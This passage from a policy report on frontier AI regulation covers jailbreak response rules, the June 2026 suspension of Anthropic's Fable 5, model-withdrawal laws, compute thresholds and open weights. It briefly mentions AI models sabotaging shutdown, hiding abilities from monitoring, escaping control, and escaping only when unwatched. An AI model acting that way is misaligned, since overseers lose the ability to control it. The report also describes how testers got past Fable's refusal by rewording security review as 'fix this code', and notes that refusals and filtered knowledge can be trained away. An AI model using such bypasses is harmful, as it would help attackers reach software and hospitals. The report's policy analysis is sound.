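| Jailbreak response | "Prompt action" | The developer fixes a CJS-4 jailbreak, or switches off the affected function, within 24 hours |

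Without the limit on wrongful refusals, a developer could comply by refusing almost everything that mentions security. Defenders also need a fixed date for wider access. On September 1, OpenAI said that Daybreak Blue users would get access to Astra for advanced cyber work after a first group of testers. In late November, they could use Astra, but only with its standard refusals, and OpenAI said it was working on changing that. OpenAI may have had good reasons for the delay, but outsiders had no date to hold it to.

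The rule also has to apply to every route to the model. Customers often reach Claude through other companies' cloud platforms. Anthropic restricted its access programme on Amazon Bedrock because that platform did not yet support the human review of safety alerts that Anthropic requires. A less careful developer could leave such a route open. Retests after an update should cover the safeguards as well as the model's abilities, and the regulator should use its own undercover testers between updates.

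Finally, the law has to specify who is liable when an approved user turns out to be a criminal. Making the developer liable for everything its customers did would lead it to approve only large companies with good lawyers, but without any liability it would have little reason to check anyone carefully. Congress could make the developer liable when it skipped a required check or ignored an alarm, and otherwise leave responsibility with the user.

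## Withdrawing a model after release

A model that passed every test can still turn out dangerous, because someone finds a new jailbreak, an update makes the model more capable, or the testers missed something. Someone then has to decide whether to limit or end access to a model people already rely on. The American government made such a decision in June 2026 without a law written for the purpose, and members of Congress have since proposed several.

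### From a corrective order to a recall

Withdrawal means ending or limiting access to a model after its release, whether an authority orders it or the developer chooses it. Suppose that a month after the launch of a model called Ferret, a researcher shows that a short prompt makes the public version write working exploits for hospital software. The mildest response is a corrective order, which gives the developer a deadline to fix the problem while Ferret stays on sale. An authority could also make the developer disable Ferret's ability to look for flaws in code but leave its other functions available. Restricting Ferret to vetted users would let hospital security teams keep using it. A suspension would make the whole model unavailable for a limited time, and a recall would withdraw it permanently.

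The stronger measures stop more misuse but also hurt more legitimate users. An authority should normally choose the mildest one that removes the danger, and suspend the whole model only if it can't tell which function is dangerous or a fix would come too late. None of these measures affects copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

A fair rule has to settle eight things before an emergency begins:

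- the trigger, meaning the event or finding that allows an authority to act;
- the standard of evidence, for instance whether someone must reproduce a jailbreak first;
- notice, meaning what the authority tells the developer and how long the developer has to respond;
- who gives the order;
- its scope, in functions, users and countries;
- its duration;
- the appeal, including whether the order stays in force in the meantime;
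- the conditions for the model's return.

The longer a suspension lasts, the stronger the evidence for it should be. An authority that has had a day to examine a jailbreak can't prove much, so on that evidence it should be able to suspend the model for a week or two, but not for a year.

### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on June 9. Within three days, the government had learned of the Amazon report on a way around Fable's safeguards. Several news outlets reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had alerted the administration himself, according to Understanding AI's *The MAGA power struggle that could decide the fate of Anthropic*. Amazon's reason for testing the model is unclear. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on it, according to a Fortune report quoted in *The Once and Future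 Fable 2*.

Politico reported that officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to take Fable down voluntarily. In a call on Friday, June 12, Dario Amodei defended the safeguards and argued that a bypass this specific was less dangerous than a broad jailbreak. The order reached the company at 5:21 that afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

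The order used export controls to require Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. It covered people inside the United States because American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its other models available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

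David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, according to New Kerala's *US Govt's export controls on Anthropic tied to safety fix* (2026), gave the government's side the next day. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak of the safeguards separating Fable from the full cyber abilities of Mythos, and that Amodei had refused the administration's request to fix it or take the model down. The government then issued the order "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*.

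Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. As the company understood it, the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and had turned up a few minor ones that were already public. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled models over such narrow jailbreaks, nearly all new releases in the industry would stop. It complied anyway, and repeated that the government should have the power to block unsafe models under a fair and transparent law. Anthropic published its statement before Sacks's post and didn't mention any request to fix the bypass, so his claim that Amodei refused one remains the administration's account.

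Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, said she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the Amazon paper (quoted in thezvi, *The Once And Future Fable #3*). The researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security issues. They then asked it to "fix this code" and turned the output into scripts that test the patches, through a manual process of several steps. A script that tests a patch usually has to try out the flaw, so the same script can show an attacker how to exploit unpatched software. Moussouris still thought these results should never have led to an export control.

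AI Village, a group that has run public attacks on AI safeguards at the DEF CON hacker conference, signed an open letter against the order on June 14. The group agreed with the government that determined attackers can get past safeguards. But AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026) argues that this is true of every model, and that the order took a tool away from people who maintain open-source software, many of whom aren't American.

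The evidence favours Anthropic on the size of the danger. The company later gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and reported that all of them produced the same demonstration. The government's best argument is that, on June 12, officials had a report of a hole in Fable's main protection and couldn't yet know how far an attacker could widen it, and the company had declined to take the model down while they found out.

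Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that on June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The less protected model came back first, which makes sense because its users had been vetted. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained the classifier that blocks Amazon's technique. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

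Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out the terms in a letter seen by Reuters, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department could bring the restrictions back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Anthropic also announced that it would give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, assign staff to help with testing, and provide computing power for government research.

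### Judging the order

The trigger for withdrawal was the weakest part of the order. No published rule specified what kind of jailbreak would lead to a model's withdrawal, and since every model has some jailbreaks, officials could have found a reason to withdraw any of them. A severity scale like the one Anthropic later proposed would at least have required officials to consider what the jailbreak added to the tools attackers already had.

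The evidence was thin, but it might have justified a very short order. Testers could have run Amazon's prompts on a few older models over a weekend and learned that those models did the same thing. Instead the order lasted 18 days, and neither side mentioned an end date when it began.

Officials spoke to Anthropic for about a day and, on Sacks's account, offered it the chance to fix the problem. A day is reasonable notice in an emergency, but a developer can't reliably fix a flaw that officials describe only over the telephone. The officials could have sent the prompts and the results in writing within an hour.

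The Commerce Department, whose secretary answers to the president, issued the order while the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the company's designation as a supply chain risk. The judge in that case had wondered whether the government's stated reason was a pretext. No public evidence shows that the June order was retaliation, and an administration trying to ruin Anthropic would hardly have restored its models in under three weeks. But the dispute gave people a reason to be suspicious, and early review by a judge would have reduced that suspicion.

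The order's scope was poorly matched to the danger. It barred a hospital in Canada from using Fable, but if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal gang could have kept using it. The order also covered the whole model, although officials were worried about one kind of request. The government could have told Anthropic to send all requests to repair code to the weaker Opus 4.8 until it had a better classifier. That would have annoyed programmers but not affected other users. Including Mythos 5 is even harder to justify on the reasons given, because its users faced fewer safeguards by design and didn't need a jailbreak.

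Anthropic had little chance of a quick appeal. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein told Understanding AI that the order was "facially plausible", because export controls can create a licensing system in practice. The main export control statute also exempts most decisions under it from the usual court review of federal agencies. A constitutional claim might have survived, but it probably would not have been decided in time to matter.

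The conditions for return grew during the negotiations. Sacks had asked only for a patch, but the final terms also included promises about future models. Those promises may be good for public safety, though Anthropic made them while its best products were off the market and, as Bove notes, while it was preparing to go public. A fair rule would put the conditions in the original order and limit them to the danger that prompted it.

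### The European power

Article 93 of the EU AI Act explicitly allows the European Commission to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission can also request that the developer comply with its duties or reduce a risk. Before making any of these requests, it can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and if the developer offers suitable commitments, the Commission can make them binding. It can fine a developer that ignores a request.

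Article 92 lets the Commission test a model itself or appoint experts to do it. The Commission can demand measures against a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU. The clause on withdrawal and recall has no such threshold of its own, and the Commission has to find only that the measure is "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably expect strong evidence before accepting a recall, but the developer of Ferret can't tell from the text how strong that evidence must be.

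The Article 93 procedure is better suited to a developer that has neglected its safeguards for months than to a jailbreak that appears suddenly, because it sets no deadlines and doesn't provide for a short provisional order. The Commission gained these enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, and doesn't appear to have publicly used Article 93 to withdraw a model.

Article 93 also can't keep an American model running in Europe. Sobhan reports that after the June order, some European lawmakers called the US government's ability to cut off access a "kill switch" and said it was a reason for Europe to build its own AI.

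### The American emergency bills

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on July 23. It would apply to AI systems built with more than $100 million worth of computing power, if the company makes at least $500 million a year from them. The company would have to be able to stop the model, cut off particular accounts and shut everything down. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the government would have no switch of its own, and the company would carry out any government order.

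The bill also encourages measures short of full withdrawal. When writing the rules, the Department of Homeland Security would have to consider slowing a model's processing, disabling some of its functions or returning it to an earlier version. It would also have to consider the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. An emergency order would have to be proportionate. The company would have to preserve the weights and operating records, tell users how the order affects them, and confirm that it had complied. Ignoring an order could cost the company $20 million a day.

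The department could issue an order only after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred, meaning that a model had sabotaged a shutdown, hidden its abilities or actions from monitoring, escaped control, or caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million of damage by doing something its developer or operator didn't intend. The definition excludes anything that happens during structured testing.

These triggers fit poorly with the events the bill's supporters cite. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*, the sponsors pointed to the Hugging Face break-in and to the export controls on Fable and Mythos. The break-in began in a cyber evaluation, so OpenAI could argue that it was part of structured testing. The Fable jailbreak involved a person misusing a model that did what he asked, and nobody had died. If someone found a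 prompt that made Ferret give complete instructions for a pathogen, the department might have to wait for deaths before acting. Congress could fix this by adding demonstrated, serious safeguard failures to the list of incidents and excluding only tests that stay inside their boundaries.

The appeal process is fast but gives the company little protection. The company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department has five days to answer. If the department doesn't answer, the request is denied. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The bill doesn't limit how long an order lasts or require the department to say how the model can return.

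The U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act, which provides for provisional and final orders, deals with more of the problems of June 2026. Every emergency order would have to describe the conduct that creates the risk, state the criteria for lifting the order, and set out any correction that would remove the danger. The Commerce Department would have to apply any relevant test methods it has published before making a final finding. An order could also apply only to versions without a particular safeguard. Under such a law, Commerce could have ordered Anthropic to stop Fable from repairing code until a new classifier passed a stated test, but only if it first found an imminent catastrophic risk, which would have been hard to show on the evidence now public.

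| Power | Trigger | Who orders | Challenge | Conditions for return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls, as used in June 2026 | National security concern | Commerce Department | Lawsuit, with poor prospects | Negotiated afterwards |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Measure is "necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | EU courts | Possibly binding commitments |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Covered incident has occurred | Homeland Security | Reconsideration, then appeals court | None required |
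| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Department | Hearing, then court after a final order | Stated in the order |

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a third bill, the SAFE AI Act, on November 19. Jacobs said it would create "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The sponsors promise due process, and Beyer said they were still seeking advice on the text. California's November recommendations include a similar shutdown power.

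Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that phrases such as "serious and immediate danger" require judgement and don't specify what evidence would be enough. That is fair, although no list of measurements could cover every emergency. Congress could list a few events that always justify a provisional order, such as the theft of a dangerous model's weights, and let officials act on other dangers only if they explain in writing why the danger is comparable. The article also warns that a company may discover during the emergency that its shutdown procedure doesn't work, or that nobody knows which other systems will fail with the model. The bills mostly leave these problems to regulators. Regular drills would reveal them sooner.

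### Finding out that something is wrong

Officials can't use any of these powers if they don't know about the problem. In June they learned of it from a large company that happened to be both Anthropic's business partner and a critic of its safeguards. An incident reporting law can require developers to tell an authority when something goes wrong, so that officials don't have to rely on this kind of luck.

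The AI Kill Switch Act would give a company 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time on Zero Energy was 15.4 hours. At that pace, an attacker could take over 23 similar networks in a row before the report was due. California's S.B. 53 also allows 15 days for most incidents, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A better rule for cyberattacks would require a two-line warning within a day and a full report later.

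The definition of an incident matters as much. The FRONTIER Act lists four kinds: unauthorised access to the weights, actual harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises the risk. Amazon's finding would not have fit any of these. The bill would also require a licensed verifier to report within seven days if new information overturned its conclusion that a model was safe enough. That requirement might cover a serious jailbreak. For imminent risks, Anthropic's draft bill sets the same 72-hour deadline for outside evaluators as the FRONTIER Act, according to Baker Botts. These deadlines depend on someone telling the evaluator about the jailbreak, so developers should have to report severe jailbreaks directly.

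Developers have reasons not to report problems, since a report may lead to an order to withdraw the model. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, points out that a developer required to report every escape from a test environment may also train its models until the reports stop. The number of reports would fall whether the models had stopped trying to escape or had learned to try only when nobody is watching.

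According to Bureau of AI, the revised FRONTIER Act would add civil penalties for near misses. If that means fining a company because a near miss happened, it will discourage companies from reporting the events regulators most need to hear about. In American aviation, by contrast, pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty for it. An AI law could likewise be lenient with a company that reports a harmless failure within a day and punish one that hides it. It should also fund other ways of finding out about failures, including protection for employees who speak up and a public channel for outside researchers. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which two House members announced in September, would have NIST develop ways to discover and control AI agents, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*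 (2026).

A jailbreak first used in Brazil could threaten a hospital in Ohio the same afternoon, but few governments are ready to pass on a warning. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they assessed had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### A drug that doctors had 90 days to replace

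American drug law has long included an emergency power of this kind. In 1977 several hundred thousand Americans were taking phenformin for diabetes. The drug sometimes caused lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half of the people who developed it. The usual process for withdrawing approval would have taken many months, so the secretary of health declared the drug an "imminent hazard" and suspended its approval without waiting for a hearing. Doctors got 90 days to move their patients to other treatments, because diabetics who suddenly stopped taking phenformin could also come to harm. A small number of patients who had no good alternative could still get it.

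An AI authority could copy both the emergency power and the care over how to use it. But a model is easier to withdraw and restore than a drug. Anthropic could switch off Fable for all its users on the day the order came, and it restored access almost as fast, whereas nobody could retrieve every pill already in people's homes. An authority can therefore suspend a model briefly while it investigates, with much less disruption than a drug recall would cause.

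The same speed is dangerous for anyone who depends on the model. If a hospital uses Ferret to check its network every night, a suspension at 5:21 in the afternoon means no check that night, while a gang using an open-weight model can continue its attacks. Some customers may not know they depend on the model. Greenberg Traurig warns that it can be embedded in companies' internal tools, sometimes in software that automatically adopts the latest version. The law could require developers of covered models to keep an earlier version ready and to test switching to it. It could also presume that vetted hospitals and infrastructure operators should keep their access unless they are the source of the danger.

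Drug regulators can also notice harm more easily. A doctor who sees a patient with lactic acidosis can ask what drugs the patient has been taking. A hospital whose computers are hacked may never learn which model the attackers used, and the attackers won't report it. Phenformin had been on the market for almost two decades before the suspension, so doctors had time to collect many cases, but a frontier model may be out of date within a year.

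### Does easy withdrawal justify lighter approval?

Governments have less reason to spend two months deciding whether to approve a model if its developer can switch it off in an hour. Wider use also reveals problems that testers miss. The government learned of Amazon's technique only after Fable's launch, despite thousands of hours of earlier attacks on the safeguards. On this view, governments should approve models quickly, watch them closely and withdraw the few that turn out badly.

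The argument for light approval is strong when harm builds up slowly and somebody notices. Suppose developers release 20 models a year, and 2 of them each help attackers do $10 million of damage a day until they are withdrawn. A 60-day review would catch both, but would cost each model's users $1 million a day in lost benefits, or $1.2 billion across all 20 models. If the government skips the review and withdraws both dangerous models after 10 days, the damage is only $200 million. Light approval costs less as long as withdrawal takes less than 60 days.

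The calculation assumes that the harm is noticed before it becomes irreversible, and that withdrawing the model then stops it. This is only partly true in cybersecurity. Intruders who used Ferret to break in may have already copied the patient records or left a hidden way back in, and switching Ferret off undoes neither. The gang also keeps any exploit that Ferret wrote.

Withdrawing a model after harm appears would do little to limit the damage from biological weapons, because the first visible sign of harm may be an outbreak. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of helping someone start an epidemic that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, and withdrawing the model once people fall ill prevents almost none of it. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh reach a similar conclusion in general terms. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, they want developers both to test for dangerous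 capabilities before deployment and to keep the ability to roll back or shut down the model.

Withdrawal also becomes harder the longer a model has been in use. The government acted three days after Fable's release, when few businesses probably depended on it. After a year, the same order might stop work in thousands of hospitals and offices, and officials would hear their complaints long before seeing any proof that the order had prevented an attack. A government that relied on withdrawal alone might become unwilling to withdraw the most widely used models.

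A power to withdraw models can lead to the strict approval it was meant to replace if it has no clear limits. A developer whose model could be withdrawn for reasons it can't predict will ask for permission before release, as OpenAI in effect did with GPT-5.6. Approval can therefore be lighter only if the grounds for withdrawal are published and developers can appeal quickly.

Regulators could reasonably accept a short review of a cyber model that stays on its developer's servers if they have a strong, well-defined power to withdraw it, developers report incidents within a day, and defenders have a tested fallback. However, safeguards against detailed help with dangerous pathogens have to work from the day of release.

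## Thresholds, open weights and foreign models

An approval rule or a withdrawal order works only if the law covers the model and the developer still controls it. Legislators have to decide which models to cover before anyone knows what those models can do. Many capable models also come from abroad or are free for anyone to download.

### How a law picks its models

Most frontier AI laws start with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, roughly one addition or multiplication. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

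The EU has two thresholds. Above 10²³ FLOP, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language or turn text into images or video, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk and requires the developer to test it and reduce its risks. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the higher threshold or learning that it will, but can argue that its model is less capable than the figure suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models.

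California's threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, including any later fine-tuning by the developer, according to the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Every developer of a model above this threshold must publish a basic report on each new model and report serious incidents. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments.

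Compute has a big advantage as a test because a developer knows how much it plans to use before training starts, whereas its model's abilities become clear only later, when someone may already be able to steal the model. But outsiders can't easily check the figure. CSIS notes that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above 10²⁶ FLOP: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. Mythos Preview, which had alarmed the White House a month earlier, wasn't on the list, perhaps only because nobody outside Anthropic could estimate its compute.

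Training compute is also only a rough guide to danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's o1-mini, which beat many larger models at mathematics and coding in 2024 but almost certainly took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Models like it also do better with more time to work on an answer, which training compute doesn't include. How to count training compute is also disputed. If a developer restarts a failed training run, or uses one model to write training data for another, two states could count the extra operations differently.

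A law can use the size of the company instead. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test is $1 billion in past or planned spending on AI research, which changes more slowly than the technology and is easier for legislators to follow. A revenue test would miss a well-funded start-up with nothing to sell yet. The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill on emergency orders, avoids this by applying its basic duties to any developer above 10²⁶ FLOP. Heavier duties begin at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years.

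The most direct way to set a threshold is by what a model can do. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh define frontier AI by its capabilities rather than by a fixed amount of compute, and the NSA's classified benchmark does something similar for hacking. But Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a law applies only to models already found to be dangerous, developers have a reason not to test for danger. A sensible law would therefore use compute or spending to decide who has to test, and the test results to decide which duties follow.

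### Four hard cases

Suppose a small company sends the imaginary model Ferret ten million questions and trains its own, much smaller model on the answers, a process called distillation. The new model may learn a good deal of Ferret's skill at finding software flaws, but training it might take only 10²⁴ FLOP. Under one of the EU AI Act's explanatory notes, the compute used to generate training data also counts, but it adds little here. If Ferret has 100 billion parameters and each answer is about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) long, producing the answers takes about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, at two operations per parameter for each token. The total is enough for the new model to count as general-purpose in the EU, but it is well below the EU's systemic risk threshold and California's threshold.

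New York's legislators tried to cover distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute, then dropped the clause. CSIS thinks the clause would have missed equally capable small models made without distillation. A Michigan bill would cover models that cost more than $5 million to develop, but only if the developer had spent over $100 million on models in the previous year. It would therefore exempt small models from small companies.

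Modified models are even harder to regulate. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for it as a developer only if the changes take more than a third of the compute used for the original. If the original figure is unknown and the model poses systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, according to the law firm Freshfields. Anyone who exceeds that threshold takes on all the systemic risk duties, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains.

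This rule protects thousands of harmless developers who adapt models for their own customers, but it can produce odd results. A company that trains a model from scratch with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is above the systemic risk threshold. If it uses the same compute to improve someone else's 10²⁶ FLOP model, it stays below the one-third threshold, even though the result is probably far more capable. Removing a model's trained refusals takes only a tiny fraction of either amount of compute. The people most likely to do that for criminal purposes wouldn't register with the Commission, so the original developer has to deal with the danger before it publishes the weights.

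Specialised biology models can fall outside rules for general-purpose AI. Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code. Its training took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, using the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each letter. That is less than a quarter of the EU's systemic risk threshold, and the model generates DNA rather than the language, images or video that the guidelines use to identify general-purpose models. When Governor Newsom vetoed California's earlier bill, he warned that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". A rule for general-purpose models is unsuitable for this risk, but a separate rule could cover biological models trained on sensitive data, such as the genomes of viruses that infect people.

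A model that a company uses only internally can still break out of a test, help build a more dangerous successor or be stolen. Ball and Ramakrishnan add the example of a developer that uses its model to trade on financial markets. A law that applies only once a model is released would not cover these uses or risks. EU rules cover internal use if it is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights, which may leave out pure research. California requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. According to Lau and colleagues, the revised FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audit requirements where AI systems help build new models.

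| Test for coverage | Small distilled model | Modified model | Specialised biology model | Internal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Usually missed | Missed unless the changes are very large | Usually missed | Caught if duties begin before release |
| Company revenue or spending | Missed if the company is small | Missed if the company is small | Missed if it comes from a small laboratory | Caught |
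| Measured capability | Caught if someone tests it | Caught if someone tests it | Caught only by a suitable biology test | Caught if the law requires tests before internal use |
| Designation by a regulator | Caught once the regulator notices | Caught once the regulator notices | Caught if the definition is broad enough | Caught only if the regulator learns of it |

Any fixed compute threshold also goes out of date. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two thirds each year, matching a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP after two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three. Meanwhile, cheaper chips bring a growing number of ordinary models above the threshold. A regulator may therefore need to raise the threshold for routine duties and lower it for a particular danger.

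The FRONTIER Act would allow the threshold to be raised but not lowered. The sponsor's summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) describes this power as a way to reach the developers who present catastrophic risk. Biometric Update reported that a Senate bill from September 2025 would require a joint resolution of Congress for any change to the 10²⁶ threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from 2027 but cannot make them itself. The EU has the best of these arrangements because the Commission can designate individual models, which lets it act on one dangerous small model without lowering the threshold for everyone.

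### Once the weights are public

Access controls, monitoring and withdrawal orders depend on the developer running the model on its own machines, so an open-weight model has none of these protections. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones in ability but far behind in safety. When the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from helping with exploits and offensive hacking, according to The Decoder. Better safeguards might have stopped a casual user, but a skilled one could have removed them with further training.

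Developers can't take back weights they have published, so it is valuable to host a model for a while before publishing its weights. Suppose tests miss a serious danger in 4% of models, and half of those dangers come to light during the first six months of hosted use. Waiting six months before publishing the weights would then cut the chance of an irreversible mistake from 4% to 2%. The FRONTIER Act lists the release of weights among the changes to a model that can require a new risk assessment, which gives regulators an opportunity to check.

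How long a restricted ability stays restricted depends on how far open-weight models lag behind. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag in general capability since January at 4 months. The gap was 8 points on its index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On hacking tasks, the two Chinese models in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* were 4 to 7 months behind. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, a newer Chinese model, 6 to 7 months behind on Epoch's cyber index.

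It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found that it had narrowed in cybersecurity since 2025, while Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) said the general gap had widened slightly since October 2025. An average can also hide a larger gap in one skill. Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 at writing exploits for 41 real flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, but far behind the leading American models. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason, which would make sense if copying another model's answers passes on its common skills better than its rare ones.

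### What a few months are worth

If an open-weight model will match Ferret in 4 to 7 months, keeping Ferret from criminals delays their access to its capabilities by about that long. Each new generation of models brings a new delay, so a lasting rule keeps attackers who rely on open-weight models behind defenders. AISI estimates that the length of hacking task models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a 4-month lag means the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as the best open-weight model can, and a 7-month lag means about 2.8 times as long.

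Restricting Ferret may itself lengthen the lag if foreign developers rely on distillation, because they can't train on its answers without access to it. The restriction doesn't slow developers who work independently.

The value of the delay then depends on how quickly defenders use it. Suppose Ferret finds a serious flaw in software that many hospitals use, and the maker issues a patch immediately. The table shows the share that would still be vulnerable when an equally capable open-weight model appears, assuming hospitals install the patch at a steady rate.

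| Time to patch half of the remaining hospitals | Still vulnerable after 4 months | Still vulnerable after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | 1% |
| 2 months | 25% | 9% |
| 6 months | 63% | 45% |
| 12 months | 79% | 67% |

If it takes six months to patch half of the hospitals, extending the delay from 4 months to 7 reduces the share still vulnerable from 63% to 45%, while keeping the 4-month delay and patching three times as fast reduces it to 25%. Governments that spend all their effort on holding models back are therefore neglecting faster patching, which may help more. According to The Decoder, AISI warns that the shorter lag leaves defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack. Open-weight models are also much cheaper to run, so more attackers will be able to use them.

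A delay of a few months helps much less in biology than in cybersecurity, though it gives DNA suppliers time to update their checks. Once someone publishes a model that can guide a novice through making a virus, that help is available permanently.

### Leaving dangerous biology out

A developer that wants to publish a model's weights can try to keep the model from learning the most dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, using an automated filter to remove text related to biological threats from some models' training data. The models trained on filtered data performed much worse on the dangerous topics but no worse on unrelated tasks.

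The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over as many as 10,000 steps. The models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with existing safeguards that developers add after the main training. Those safeguards typically fail after a few dozen steps. But the filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt, so someone who gives such a model a search engine and the right scientific papers may get much of the help the filter was meant to prevent.

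These models were small, and nobody has shown that filtering works as well on much larger ones, which might work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology they had learned. The protection also depends on how easily an attacker can find the missing data. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), Black, Hanke and colleagues trained the model further on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans, and it got better at predicting the sequences of other such viruses. Viral genomes are in public databases, so the filter was fairly easy to undo.

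Filtering training data is still the most promising safeguard for open-weight models in biology, because it makes an attacker collect the dangerous material and judge whether it is correct. Filtering also makes the model less useful to legitimate scientists, but they could use a hosted, unfiltered version with identity checks. A law could require developers to filter the data and have experts test whether they can train the knowledge back in before publishing the weights of a very capable model.

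The method is much less useful in cybersecurity. Ferret finds flaws because it understands programs well, and a developer can't remove that understanding without making Ferret bad at programming.

### The case for open release

A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers, so patient records never leave the building. It can adapt the model to its own needs, and no company or government can switch it off. The June order against Anthropic made that last advantage obvious to foreign customers. Researchers can study a model's weights directly and publish what they find without the developer's permission. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) also mentions easier collaboration.

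Open weights also lower prices. *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, a paper from the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, explains that any company with servers can offer such a model, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing. The paper says that Chinese models have become the world's default choice for open weights, partly because American companies release theirs too irregularly for customers to plan around. It proposes exempting American developers from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

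A release schedule makes sense for cyber abilities, which become less dangerous as people fix the flaws a model can find. A one-year-old version of Ferret would probably do little damage to a well-maintained network, though it could still hurt a hospital with old machines. Dangerous biological knowledge doesn't become safer with age, so the independent evaluation should be able to override the schedule and block a release for as long as the danger lasts.

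Supporters of open release also argue that holding back an American model achieves nothing if a Chinese one gives the same help. Even where that is true, it doesn't justify publishing the weights of a frontier model that is months ahead of every open-weight model, because the release would eliminate the delay that defenders rely on.

### How far a national law reaches

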